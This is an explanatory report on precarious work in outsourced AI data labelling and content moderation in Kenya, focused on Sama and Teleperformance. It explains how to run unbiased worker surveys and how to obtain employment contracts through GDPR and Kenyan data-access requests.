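# Precarious work in outsourced AI data labour: short contracts, overtime and round-the-clock availability, and how to document them

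## What outsourced AI data work is and who employs the workers

Data work is the human labour that prepares, labels, checks or evaluates data for AI systems. Most of these systems learn from examples, and people have to label what many of the examples show. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures that more than 50,000 people labelled by hand. In 2012, ImageNet was used to show how well the technique called deep learning worked. Similar work continues after a model's release, because its makers need people to check its output.

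AI companies employ their own engineers but rarely the people who do data work. They buy most of that work from outside, often from an outsourcing firm, which employs staff to carry out part of another company's operations. Such a firm is called a BPO, short for business process outsourcing, and the company that buys from it is the client. The same industry runs call centres, its best-known service. Much of the data work goes to countries with lower wages, including India, the Philippines, Madagascar and Kenya. Conditions in Kenya are the best known, partly because workers there have gone to court, formed a union and helped researchers run surveys.

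### Three typical tasks

In image labelling, a worker opens a frame of video from a car's camera and draws a box, or a closer-fitting polygon, around each pedestrian and vehicle. Software trained on many labelled frames learns to find pedestrians and vehicles itself. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study that the Aapti Institute wrote for Germany's development agency, GIZ, reports from consultations in Africa that firms hand out these tasks without explaining what the data is for.

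Workers who rate a model's answers read a question and a chatbot's reply, then judge whether the reply is accurate, safe and coherent. This work is ongoing because a model's performance drifts over time and users ask new kinds of questions.

A content moderator reviews material posted online, such as a video a user has reported, and decides whether it breaks the platform's rules. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) point out that these decisions accumulate into data sets, which platforms then use to train automatic detection systems. The study, a joint project of academics, a data-rights organisation and the African Content Moderators Union, includes a survey of 81 current and former workers, nearly all of them moderators.

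### A shift in a delivery centre

Outsourcing firms run most of this work from delivery centres, offices where staff work on projects for several clients. Of the 67 people who told Pidoux and colleagues where they worked, 37 worked only on site and three worked entirely from home.

Workers log in and take items one at a time from a queue. According to GIZ, moderators and annotators often have seconds for each item, in queues of hundreds or thousands per shift, and many must keep their accuracy at 98% or 99%. Those figures come from several countries and kinds of task, so they may not apply to a particular centre. One manager in Pidoux and colleagues' project had to hold his team to 50 tasks a day. A "task" can be a glance at a photograph or a long piece of video, so a target is hard to interpret without knowing the kind of task.

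Workers spend much of a shift on activities other than new tasks. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based research project that scores companies on working conditions, interviewed 32 current and recent workers at the outsourcing firm Sama in Kenya and Uganda. They said they had to correct tasks that had failed a quality check (which the firm calls "rework"), attend meetings and take part in wellness sessions. Supervisors walked the floor to monitor them. Elsewhere, software does some of the monitoring by timing each item and flagging workers who stop.

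### From the client's order to the worker's desk

People who wear Meta's smart glasses record video, and some of that footage goes to Nairobi, where workers review and label it. The Kenyan news site HapaKenya (2026) identifies the labelling company as Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, Sama's Kenyan arm. How the parties divided decisions on this project is not public, but studies of other projects describe the steps involved.

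The outsourcing chain starts with the client, which decides how much data it wants, by when and to what quality standard. The client also writes the instructions, which control the work more closely than a customer's specification usually does. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) examined 210 instruction documents and held 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients at three platforms in Venezuela and one outsourcing firm in Argentina. They found that clients use the instructions to impose categories set in advance, and that poverty leaves workers little choice but to apply them without argument.

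The outsourcing firm agrees to a price for the order, assigns staff to it and turns the client's requirements into a daily target for each person. In 2025, Sama partly automated this last step with a system that calculates targets from a team's average performance. A team leader then passes the target on to the workers. Pidoux and colleagues report that the manager with the quota of 50 tasks enforced it through "direct pressure on subordinates". Some centres also have quality auditors and a supervisor who deals with the client, so a worker's complaint may pass through three people before it reaches anyone with authority over the order.

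The price the client pays the outsourcing firm is the hardest link to examine. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* notes that Sama did not disclose what its contract with Meta was worth. The outsourcing firm sets wages but has to fund them from what the client pays. Based on the theory of global supply chains, Tubaro and colleagues expect this to hold wages down, because a few large buyers can play many suppliers off against one another. An auditor would need both the client's price and the payroll to test this in a given case.

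The outsourcing firm signs the workers' employment contracts, which matters a good deal in court. Moderators who reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi had contracts with Sama, and when they sued, Meta answered that it did not employ them and that a Kenyan court had no authority over a company based elsewhere. In April 2023 a Kenyan judge ruled that the Employment and Labour Relations Court could hear the case, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, an organisation that tracks complaints against companies. That ruling settled only jurisdiction, and *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) describes the dispute over who is responsible for the workers as still running in November 2026.

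A client can determine whether jobs exist even though it has no contract with the workers. When Meta withdrew an order in April 2026, Sama sent redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). A client's wishes can also influence an individual dismissal. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Motaung, who led an attempt to unionise Sama's Facebook moderators in 2019. In his dismissal letter, Sama wrote that his actions had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

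Workers do not always name the same employer. In a survey, Pidoux and colleagues asked workers to name the company as it appeared in their contract and allowed several answers. Of the 68 people who replied, 15 chose Facebook or Meta, and four of those 15 chose no outsourcing firm. Some may have had a contract with Meta, but the survey data are not enough to confirm this. An investigator should therefore ask separately who signed the contract, who pays the wage and whose product the work was for.

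### Employees and platform workers

Many data workers have no employment contract. They register on a task platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, Clickworker or Remotasks, do small jobs from home and earn a fee for each. The platform treats them as self-employed, so minimum-wage law and social security usually don't cover them. Software assigns the jobs and checks the results. Outsourcing firms, by contrast, typically hire people as employees who work in an office under human managers.

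Outsourcing firms charge significantly more per piece than platforms do. Miceli and Posada explain that many clients pay the difference because they expect better data from a specialised firm and can talk directly to its managers. Secrecy is another reason, since a company with sensitive data or a product in development is reluctant to show it to an anonymous crowd. Platforms suit clients that need a large volume of work done quickly or extra workers for a short peak.

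The line between online task marketplaces and companies that manage their own workers has become less clear. Clickworker and Appen began as marketplaces and now also hire, train and supervise teams for particular projects. Microsoft runs its own task platform, staffed by self-employed people whom other companies recruit. A worker's employment status is therefore easier to judge from the contract, and from whether pay is based on hours or tasks, than from the type of company. Findings about employees in a Nairobi delivery centre do not carry over to platform workers, even where both do the same labelling work.

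### Sama and Teleperformance in Kenya

Most of the Kenyan evidence concerns two firms. Sama, based in San Francisco, began as Samasource and recruited young people from poor neighbourhoods for digital work, an approach that development agencies call impact sourcing. When Fairwork assessed it in 2025, it had more than 3,000 workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. It had delivery centres in Nairobi and Gulu, and until shortly before the assessment also in Kampala. Its staff labelled and checked data and evaluated models for retailers, farming businesses, makers of self-driving vehicles and others. Its clients have included Microsoft, NASA, Sony, Walmart and above all Meta, which first hired it in 2017 for labelling work that involved about 1,500 staff.

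Sama also moderated content for Facebook. In January 2023 it announced that it would leave that business. It cut about 200 jobs and stopped moderating in March 2023, but continued its annotation work. Testimony from Sama's Facebook moderators therefore describes conditions up to early 2023, whereas Fairwork's later interviews concern mainly annotators. Citing a letter to Sama's creditors, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* on 9 November 2026 that the firm was winding down and selling its assets.

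Teleperformance is a multinational outsourcing group whose Kenyan business was formerly called Majorel. Majorel took over the Facebook moderation project when Sama gave it up, and it also moderated TikTok. In the litigation, the moderators allege that Majorel refused to hire people from Sama and that Meta had told it to do so. Older documents and many workers still use the name Majorel, so a search for records of the Kenyan operation has to include both names. A dependable headcount for the operation is hard to find.

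### How many firms, and how large

The first map of the industry in Africa, by Pidoux and colleagues, shows 17 firms. Six have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America, four in Europe, one in the Middle East and one in South-east Asia. Only ten currently run operations in Africa, and between them they are present in 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Some of the others, such as Toloka AI, recruit African workers remotely and have no local office.

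The researchers used company websites and what union members knew of their former employers. This is a sensible method for studying a secretive trade, but it can miss firms that no member has worked for, or mistake an office for a data-work site. Many outsourcing firms describe everything they do as "call centre services", and a contract may use the title "customer service representative" for someone who also labels data and moderates posts. An inspector who searches a staff list for "annotator" or "moderator" will miss such workers, so it is safer to ask people what they did during their last shift.

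The map's staffing figures are less reliable than its geography. It lists 3,047,956 employees for one firm, Africashore, about a thousand times Sama's workforce in Kenya. That is hardly credible and is probably an error in copying or processing the data. It also lists 410,000 employees for Teleperformance Nigeria and 82,000 for Majorel Kenya, which look like worldwide totals for the parent groups. These figures are too unreliable to add up or to use to estimate how many Africans do data work. The mapping project's conclusion that large multinationals dominate the industry may well be right, but it is weaker because it relies on the same figures.

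### What counts as precarious

Writers on data work use "precarious" for various complaints. Fairwork applies it to contracts of one to three months and to jobs without guaranteed hours. Pidoux and colleagues extend it to low wages, routine overwork and the silencing of staff. A narrower definition, which is easier to test, is that work is precarious when the worker can neither predict nor control its duration, hours or income. This definition includes well-paid jobs that may end next month and treats low but secure salaries as a separate problem.

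The definition does not include health, but any inquiry should cover it, because both insecurity and the material workers look at can make them ill. An investigator can ask five questions about any job in the industry and should record the answers separately, since a worker may be protected in some respects but not others.

1. How long is the job? The end date in the contract is only a start; renewals and any unpaid gap between contracts matter too.
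2. How many hours does the worker put in, by contract and in fact?
3. At what times, and who decides them?
4. For what pay, and does it cover every hour of required activity and the cost of living?
5. At what cost to health, and does the harm come from the content, the workload or the fear of losing the job?

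## How to run and read a survey of data workers

Pidoux and colleagues found no official register of data workers in Africa, so researchers have no list from which to draw a random sample and must rely on volunteers. Whom they invite and what they ask then affect who answers, and statistical methods can do little to correct for this afterwards.

The African Content Moderators Union and PersonalData.IO, a data-rights organisation in Switzerland, ran a questionnaire and describe its design in unusual detail. Their project lasted from August 2024 to March 2025. Of the 81 respondents, 67 (83%) were unemployed at the time and 78 (96%) were content moderators, 18 of whom also labelled data. Of the 66 who gave a location, 62 (94%) were in Kenya, and 48 of the 68 who named an employer named Sama.

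### Choose the population

"Data workers in Kenya" is too vague to survey. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires researchers to state the rules they use to define a population, including place and time. For data work, those rules should also cover the task, the type of firm and whether former staff count.

Including former staff can change a survey's results a great deal. Suppose a delivery centre has 100 jobs. Eighty people stay all year, and the firm refills the other 20 jobs every three months, so 160 people work there over the year, 80 of them in three-month jobs. A survey of current staff would correctly find that 20% are in three-month jobs, while a survey of everyone who worked there during the year would correctly find that 50% were.

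A sample in which 83% are out of work heavily over-represents people whose jobs ended, so it probably overstates how common dismissals and non-renewed contracts are. Pidoux and colleagues reply that this matters less in an industry where contracts turn over quickly. That reply is reasonable for what former staff say about their tasks or shifts, but weak for what they say about losing the job.

Former staff also describe past conditions, which for Sama's former moderators means those up to early 2023, and later reforms may have changed them. Investigators can separate the periods by asking for the month each job began and ended. If almost everyone in the sample is a moderator, the results will probably overstate how much distress content causes workers who draw boxes around cars in images.

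### Recruit without the employer

An employer has the staff list and can fill an interview schedule in a day, but the interviews it arranges can make conditions look better than they are. Managers can pick contented people, and workers may hold back criticism because they know the firm knows who was interviewed. When researchers visited Sama's delivery centres in 2023, the company arranged most of their 46 interviews and held them in its own meeting rooms. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) reports that some workers said managers had personally invited them.

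To guard against this, the team used snowball sampling, in which each participant suggests others, to find a separate group of current and former staff without Sama's knowledge (Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues, 2023, *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023*). Interviews arranged by a company can still be useful. For example, senior managers told the team that most employees might be on yearly contracts, while most of the workers interviewed described contracts of one or three months.

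In the 2024–25 survey, the union sent the questionnaire link through its own network. Workers who distrust their employer may trust a union, and former staff have no other shared point of contact. But people in touch with a union are more likely to have had a dispute at work, which would increase reported grievances.

The survey could also understate fear and overtime among people still in work. The Japan Times (2023) quoted organisers as saying that some union members feared losing their jobs if their membership became known. Current employees with that fear may avoid any form a union sends them, and people who work the longest hours have the least time to fill one in.

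Payment also affects who takes part. Respondents to the union's questionnaire received nothing, which favours people who care strongly about the subject. In 2025 Fairwork paid its interviewees an hourly rate above the local living wage. Payment brings in people with milder views, but in an online survey it can also tempt people to answer twice. AAPOR requires researchers to disclose any incentive and whatever they did to prevent repeat entries.

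Recruiting through several routes, such as a union, a university and leaflets at bus stops near a delivery centre, is safer than relying on one. Giving each route its own survey link makes it possible to compare the answers. If people recruited through the union report a problem far more often than those who picked up a leaflet, the difference gives a rough idea of how much the route affects the results.

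### Write the questions with workers

Researchers and union members met online every week for one to two hours. The union members described their time in the industry, the researchers noted problems that kept coming up, and the group turned these into survey questions. The group also adjusted the wage brackets to local salaries. Every union member then reviewed the form and timed how long it took to complete.

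Outsiders would struggle to do this alone, because they may not know that "the bench" means an unpaid wait for a new contract, or which job titles hide moderation work. But the five union authors had all worked for Sama or Majorel, so they could easily have missed problems particular to other firms. A trial with a few people outside the union, including image labellers still in work, would reduce that risk.

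Small differences in wording can change what an answer means. Respondents chose from a list of challenges, one of which Pidoux and colleagues describe both as "fear of reprisal for speaking up" and as "Risk of losing your job for speaking out". A worker can see a risk without feeling afraid, or fear a punishment milder than dismissal. AAPOR requires researchers to publish the exact wording for this reason. Asking about events, such as whether the respondent saw a colleague lose work after complaining, also helps because someone else can check whether they happened.

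### Protect identity

Even without names, a firm, a job title, a gender and a shift may together identify one person. AAPOR's code forbids researchers from publishing details that would identify a participant when combined with other available information, and directs them to consider what AI tools could work out. PersonalData.IO kept the answers on a secured server in Switzerland that only project members could access. A researcher should also set a minimum group size before looking at the data and publish no figures for smaller groups.

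Workers also need to know what they can safely disclose. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) found that moderators had signed restrictive non-disclosure agreements without receiving a copy. Respondents without a copy can't check the terms, so a questionnaire should not ask for client names or project details unless the inquiry needs them.

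People may not admit to sensitive experiences, even on an anonymous form. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of one remedy at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. The researchers asked some workers directly about harassment by their supervisor. For others, the computer recorded a random share of answers as complaints whatever the worker had said, so a recorded "yes" did not prove that a particular person had complained. The survey covered 2,245 workers, according to VoxDev, a website on development economics.

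Reports of physical harassment rose by 288% with this method, reports of sexual harassment by 269% and reports of threatening behaviour by 46%. Leaving out which team a worker belonged to made no significant difference. Asking data workers directly about bullying or harassment may therefore produce figures that are much too low.

The researcher can estimate the overall rate because the random share is known. If the computer turns 20% of all answers into "yes" and 36% of the recorded answers are "yes", the estimate is (0.36 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or 20%. The method adds random error. With 63 respondents, the standard error would rise from about 5 percentage points to nearly 8, so the method suits a survey of a large workforce better than one of a few dozen people.

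### Decide which questions are optional, and count the answers to each

Pidoux and colleagues made every question optional because respondents might face retaliation. As a result, 63 of the 81 respondents gave the length of their contract, 58 answered on pay and 55 said how often their contract had been renewed. A percentage based on those 55 doesn't cover the other 26, who may have skipped the question because it didn't apply, they couldn't remember or they were afraid.

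Pidoux and colleagues suggest that future surveys make the core questions compulsory and the sensitive ones optional. That conflicts with AAPOR's rule that participants may decline any question. A form can satisfy both by requiring a response to each core question but including "prefer not to say" and "does not apply" among the choices, which also lets the researcher see why an answer is missing.

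A survey report should give the denominator beside every percentage. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), which presents another survey of Kenyan data workers, gives separate percentages for men and women but not the number of people in each group. There were 57 responses, split roughly evenly between the two, so one person changes a group's figure by about 3.5 percentage points. In the union's survey, 61 people gave their contracted hours and 62 gave their actual hours, so the two should be compared person by person, among those who answered both questions.

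### Interpret the results with workers

The academics did the calculations and then discussed the results with the union members. Workers can explain patterns that would puzzle an outsider, such as answers that name both Sama and Facebook as the employer.

A group with a common grievance may find an explanation for every awkward result. A simple precaution is to fix the counts before the meeting and note which explanations came up only afterwards. Further questions to respondents can then test those explanations.

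### Two other designs

WageIndicator, a foundation that collects wage data, designed and distributed its survey with the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group with 1,100 members. Fairwork interviewed workers for both of its assessments of Sama. During the second, Sama did not allow site visits or a company-wide survey, so Fairwork had to find interviewees through outside contacts.

| Study | Who answered | How they were reached | Main likely distortion |
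|---|---|---|---|
| Pidoux and colleagues | 81 people, mostly former moderators | Union network | Too many people who lost their jobs |
| WageIndicator | 57 platform and outsourcing workers | Data Labelers Association | Fear of job loss above its usual level |
| Fairwork | 32 current or recent Sama workers | Unions, worker groups and a public call | Too many people with a complaint |

WageIndicator's survey took place during the mass redundancies that followed Meta's withdrawal from Sama in 2026. Nine in ten respondents said they were worried about their future, and WageIndicator acknowledges that the layoffs may have raised that figure. A survey run during a crisis is useful for recording it but gives a poor baseline. The survey also mixed self-employed people who look for tasks online with employees on fixed shifts. These groups face different kinds of insecurity, so an average across both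 may not describe either one.

Fairwork's sample was the smallest but the best suited to finding out how one firm, Sama, operated at the time. Several dozen workers came forward, and the researchers gave priority to those who worked at Sama or had done so in the previous 12 months. In an interview of about an hour, a researcher can ask follow-up questions, which isn't possible with a tick-box questionnaire. Fairwork did not aim for a representative sample, so the number of the 32 interviewees who mentioned a problem is a poor guide to how common it was.

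The three studies are not fully independent. The Data Labelers Association helped Fairwork find participants and also ran the survey with WageIndicator. Mophat Okinyi, a union co-author of the 81-person study, helped Fairwork with recruitment too. Some people may have taken part in more than one study, so agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than if each had recruited through a separate network. Future surveys could ask respondents which earlier studies they joined.

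### A worked example: how many workers fear reprisal?

Of the 63 people who answered the union's question about challenges, 52 (82.5%) chose fear of reprisal for speaking up. If those 63 had been a random sample of a large workforce, a statistician could calculate a 95% interval. The method that produces it would capture the true share in about 95 of every 100 such samples. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is:

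(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.825), n is the number of answers (63) and z is 1.96, the value for a 95% confidence interval. The interval is about 71% to 90%.

The formula for the confidence interval uses only the share and the number of answers, so it would give the same interval if all 63 respondents had been union organisers, or if a manager had picked them. The interval measures how much the share would vary between random samples, but these respondents were not chosen at random.

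Even among the 81 respondents, the share who feared reprisal depends on how the 18 who left the question blank would have answered. If none of them feared reprisal, the share would be 52 out of 81, or 64%, which is below the bottom of the interval. If all of them did, it would be 70 out of 81, or 86%. The lower figure is plausible, because a worker with no complaints could have ticked nothing on a list of challenges.

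The workers who never opened the form are a bigger unknown. The observed odds of fearing reprisal are 52 to 11, or about 4.7 to 1. If workers who feared reprisal were three times as likely to answer as those who did not, the true odds would be about 1.6 to 1, or a share of 61%. If they were five times as likely to answer, the true share would be 49%, and if they were only half as likely, it would be 90%. Nobody has measured this ratio, and it could plausibly be above or below one, because fearful workers may answer to air a grievance or stay silent to protect themselves.

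A larger sample of the same kind would not reduce the error from who chose to answer. With 6,300 answers and the same percentage, the interval, which covers only sampling error, would shrink to roughly 82% to 83%. Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose that election polls report a total margin of error that includes both kinds of error. They build on the mean square error, which adds the square of the bias to the sampling variance. If the true share were 61%, the bias would be about 21 percentage points and the combined error about 22, whereas the sampling error alone is under 5.

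Researchers often try to repair a sample by weighting, which gives more influence to the answers of under-represented groups. OPRE (2024), a US government research office, warns that for samples like this one the probability of taking part cannot be known and the weights depend on strong assumptions. There are also no reliable totals for African data workers to weight towards. AAPOR allows a measure of precision for a volunteer sample only if the researcher describes and justifies the model behind it. Pidoux and colleagues rightly call their study exploratory and do not claim it is representative.

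Fear was common both among people who named Sama and among those who did not, so Sama's large share of the sample does not by itself explain the high figure. The percentage for people who named Sama works out to 38 of 48, which means 14 of the 15 others also reported fear. Fifteen people are too few to rank the firms.

### When a union is a co-author

Union co-authorship gave the researchers access to people whom no company would have listed for them, and knowledge of firms that had changed their names. But an employer's lawyer could argue that the authors knew which answer they wanted and controlled who received the form. The five union authors say the end of their own contracts fits a pattern of retaliation for their advocacy, and they then helped to ask other workers about retaliation. The project's web page, *DATA4MODS*, says the project was meant to help moderators "prove and improve"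 their working conditions.

The union authors' interest in the results is a reason to check the work, but not to discard it. An employer running its own survey would have an interest too. Pidoux and colleagues named the union authors' former employers and disclosed their disputes, so readers can take these into account. Some results also favoured an employer. Most respondents from Majorel reported actual hours within the range in their contracts, which a form designed only to collect complaints would be unlikely to show.

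The division of labour is a weaker answer to the objection. The academics did the statistical analysis, but the three lead authors also hold posts at PersonalData.IO, which campaigns on data rights. And the most likely source of bias is recruitment, which the union handled. Recruiting through separate routes would test for that bias directly. An outside analyst could also repeat the calculations from anonymised data, if the groups are large enough to keep individuals from being identified.

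Documents are a stronger check because the employer wrote them. Tighanimine and colleagues used European data-protection law to recover employment contracts from the firms, and an investigator can compare the contract terms with what workers reported. Fairwork's procedure is also worth copying. Outside reviewers assess an anonymised summary of the evidence, and the company may then respond with its own evidence. In a union survey, the firm should see only grouped results, since a single detailed answer could reveal who gave it.

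### What a volunteer survey can establish

A volunteer survey can establish that a practice exists, even if people with complaints were more likely to respond, as long as their accounts are true. The evidence is strong when workers reached through different routes describe the same details, or when the firm's own conduct confirms them. For example, workers told researchers about the bench in 2023 and again for the 2025 assessment, and Sama then amended its leave policy to cover people returning from the bench.

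Interviews can also show how a practice works. Fairwork's interviewees said the fear of going on the bench made them work longer hours and kept them from raising problems. An investigator can then check, for example, whether people who complained had their contracts renewed less often than colleagues with similar performance scores.

None of the three studies can show how common a practice is across the industry. Measuring this at even one firm would require a complete staff list, a random sample from it and persistent follow-up of people who did not reply. A labour inspector who can demand a payroll could do this, as could a client that made access a condition of its contract. The employer should not learn who was selected, and the survey would still need the kind of protection tested in Bangladesh, because frightened people can give false answers even when they are chosen at random.

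## How to obtain employment contracts and what they can prove

An investigator can ask the worker or the employer for the employment contract, or help the worker make a subject access request, which is a legal demand for the personal data an organisation holds about the person asking.

### Three ways to get the documents

The worker's own copy of the contract is the quickest to get, and an investigator can read it without the employer knowing. It may not contain all the terms, because firms spread them over several documents. Tighanimine and colleagues found that one Sama moderator's salary appeared in the offer letter but not in the contract. An investigator should ask for everything the worker signed or received, including offer letters, extensions and attachments. Workers may also not have copies of some papers they signed, such as non-disclosure agreements (NDAs).

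An employer can provide far more contracts, up to those of its whole workforce, but it chooses which ones to show. It might supply a blank template or a recently improved version. Voluntary disclosure can still reveal unflattering facts. With Sama's cooperation, for example, Fairwork could confirm from contracts that short terms were common, though it did not examine individual clauses in detail. An auditor will get better evidence by picking names at random from the payroll and asking for those people's signed contracts, with identifying details removed.

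A firm is legally required to answer a subject access request. But the firm initially decides what counts as personal data, and it may leave out documents that describe a job rather than a person. Each request covers only one worker. The employer also learns that this worker is collecting records, which someone still in the job may not want to risk.

Using more than one method is worthwhile where possible. For example, a worker's photograph of a signed page can show that the firm left something out of its reply.

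### How to make a subject access request

Tighanimine and colleagues helped five former moderators, three from Teleperformance and two from Sama, request their records under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The exchanges ran from November 2024 to March 2025.

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Article 12 allows the organisation one month to respond, plus two more in complex cases. Article 20, on data portability, lets people receive data in a machine-readable format, but only data they provided themselves. Article 15 is therefore more useful for obtaining a contract the employer drafted.

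The procedure had six steps:

1. **Find the channel.** Each worker searched the former employer's website for its privacy policy, its data protection officer and its procedure for requests.
2. **Record the process.** The workers documented every stage and turned their notes into tutorials for colleagues.
3. **List the data.** Before writing to the firm, each worker listed the data they knew it had collected about them during their daily work.
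4. **Send the request in two stages.** The first message asked only whether the firm held data about the worker. Once it confirmed this, the worker sent a longer request naming the categories wanted. PersonalData.IO's data protection officer helped to draft these from a template, the worker's list and the firm's privacy policy.
5. **Follow up.** Workers whose data the firm withheld sent up to three further requests, and the last of these invoked their fundamental rights.
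6. **Analyse the reply.** A sociologist went through the files with each worker separately. The workers chose which documents to share, the sociologist anonymised them and compared the clauses, and the group then discussed the results.

The third step is easy to skip, but a worker who hasn't made a list beforehand is unlikely to notice what is missing from the reply.

Sama accepted requests by email to its data protection officer. Teleperformance required an online form whose preset options did not let workers request access and portability together, so they had to fill it in twice. The form was linked to a no-reply address, so workers could not write back when the company's response was incomplete. One worker was sent instructions for a new procedure, but the link was broken and the worker ended up back at the original form. Tighanimine and colleagues think that people without legal support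 would be unlikely to overcome such barriers. Anyone repeating the exercise should keep dated screenshots and also write directly to the data protection officer.

### What the firms sent

The five requests produced three employment contracts, one appointment letter setting out conditions of employment, and two NDAs. The two former Sama moderators each received a contract and an NDA. Of the three Teleperformance workers, one received a contract, another received the appointment letter, and the third received only a data collection form and the company's policy on how long it keeps records.

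Teleperformance also sent all three a link to their payslips. Two had lost their login details when they left, and the firm gave them no way to recover these. The third logged in but could not download the payslips.

Sama's files were much fuller, with four folders of documents ranging from background checks to warning letters and redundancy notices. The two moderators had held similar roles but did not get the same documents. One file lacked a performance rating, some of the payslips and the second page of the NDA, which held clauses 4 to 11 of 17. Those clauses included one that keeps the worker bound after leaving and one that lets the company seek a court order. Sama supplied the complete agreement after a second request, and nothing shows that it removed the page on purpose. An investigator should still count pages and clause numbers as soon as a document arrives.

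Employers may delete records after a job ends. Teleperformance told one worker that it keeps employment data for five years after a job ends, as Kenyan employment law requires. It told another that it deletes much of its data, including attendance records, appraisals, leave records and building access logs, 12 or 20 months after deactivating an employee's account. Attendance records are among the best evidence of hours actually worked, so a worker who suspects unpaid overtime should ask for them before leaving or soon afterwards. Former Sama staff have another reason to ask soon, because the firm is winding down.

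Tighanimine and colleagues list the two Sama moderators under Nigeria, but the moderators' files contained work permits and foreigners' identity documents, and their agreements name Kenyan companies. They were probably foreign nationals working in Kenya, in which case the documents are not evidence of the contracts used for jobs done in Nigeria. Their redundancy notices also suggest that the contracts date from before Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023.

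### Whether European law covers workers in Africa

Tighanimine and colleagues argue that the GDPR applies to any organisation that processes personal data flowing into or out of the EU, wherever the people concerned live. Their reading would cover many outsourcing firms, but it is broader than the law's text.

Article 3 of the GDPR sets two main tests, which Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board provides clarifications on territorial scope of GDPR* calls "establishment" and "targeting". Data crossing a border is not enough on its own to meet either test. An organisation meets the first if it processes the data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, even if the processing happens elsewhere. The second covers organisations outside the EU that target people inside it, so it doesn't help a moderator in Nairobi.

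The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, states in its guidelines that the GDPR may apply to only some of a company's processing (EDPB, 2019). Having an employee in the EU is not enough by itself to bring a company under the law, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB adopts final version of guidelines on territorial scope of the GDPR*. A company outside the EU also does not come under the GDPR merely because it hires a European firm to process its data, according to the law firm Fieldfisher's note *Does the EDPB answer frequently asked questions on territorial scope*. A Kenyan employer would therefore not come under the law just by using a payroll service in Ireland.

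A worker needs to connect the personnel records to the activities of a European office. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, so the worker's claim is fairly strong if staff there manage personnel systems for Kenya, and weaker if the Kenyan subsidiary keeps its own records. Sama, an American firm, had an office in the Netherlands, but the claim looks doubtful if that office had no part in managing Kenyan staff. Useful evidence includes the company named in the privacy policy and the addresses on emails from the personnel department.

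Both firms at first refused, saying that Kenyan law applied, not the GDPR. When the workers insisted, pointing to the firms' European operations, both complied in part. Tighanimine and colleagues conclude that invoking the GDPR "created enforceable rights". The replies are better evidence that pressure can work than that the rights are enforceable, because a company may answer a letter to avoid a dispute without accepting that it had to, and no court or regulator ruled on these five requests. Tighanimine and colleagues also call the missing contract at Teleperformance a breach of the GDPR, but this is true only if the GDPR applies and the firm still held the contract.

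### Kenya's own access right

When the firms answered that Kenyan law applied, the workers could have asked for the same records under that law. Regulation 9 of *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* (Kenya Law, 2022) gives people the right to see the personal data an organisation holds about them. The organisation must comply within seven days and may not charge. The GDPR allows one month, and under Kenyan law a worker in Nairobi doesn't have to show any connection with Europe. The law firm Bowmans writes in *Kenya* (2025) that people may request a wide range of information.

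Regulation 13 lets an authorised person make the request on another person's behalf, so a union officer could file for many workers at once. The employer may delay a request if it doubts that the worker gave permission, so it helps to attach a signed authorisation.

If the employer refuses, the worker can complain to the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner. Under the complaint rules in the legal database CYRILLA, complaining is free, a representative can file the complaint, and the office must acknowledge it within seven days. In a case summarised on the site Vellum, a man applied for a job at Faulu Microfinance Bank, and information about a pending criminal matter counted against him. He asked for the information and its source, and the bank refused. The office ruled that the bank had infringed his right of access. The ruling shows that this right can apply to an employer's files,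 although the case did not concern an employment contract.

By January 2026 the office had received 9,061 complaints and issued 184 compensation orders, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The orders equal about 2% of complaints, but this isn't a success rate, because a worker who only wants documents can win without compensation.

Tighanimine and colleagues describe data protection laws in many African countries as weak and note that they do not directly address workers' data. A general right of access can still cover an employee's records. Tighanimine and colleagues did not test the Kenyan route, so nobody knows how Sama or Teleperformance would have responded. A worker in Kenya should probably invoke both laws in the same letter so that the firm cannot avoid answering by saying that the other law applies.

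### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments would let an organisation refuse a request for personal data, or charge for it, if the person is abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) explains that an employer could make this claim against a worker seeking evidence for a pay dispute. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) warns that firms could also delay their answers. The Commission presents the package as a simplification and estimates it would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

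Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the amendments to four past workplace cases. In one, Uber drivers had used access requests to find out how the company's systems affected their work, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose specified data. The researchers argue that drivers would find it harder to get the same result under the amendments. They work for a trade union body and so could be expected to oppose the change, but their reading fits the Commission's wording.

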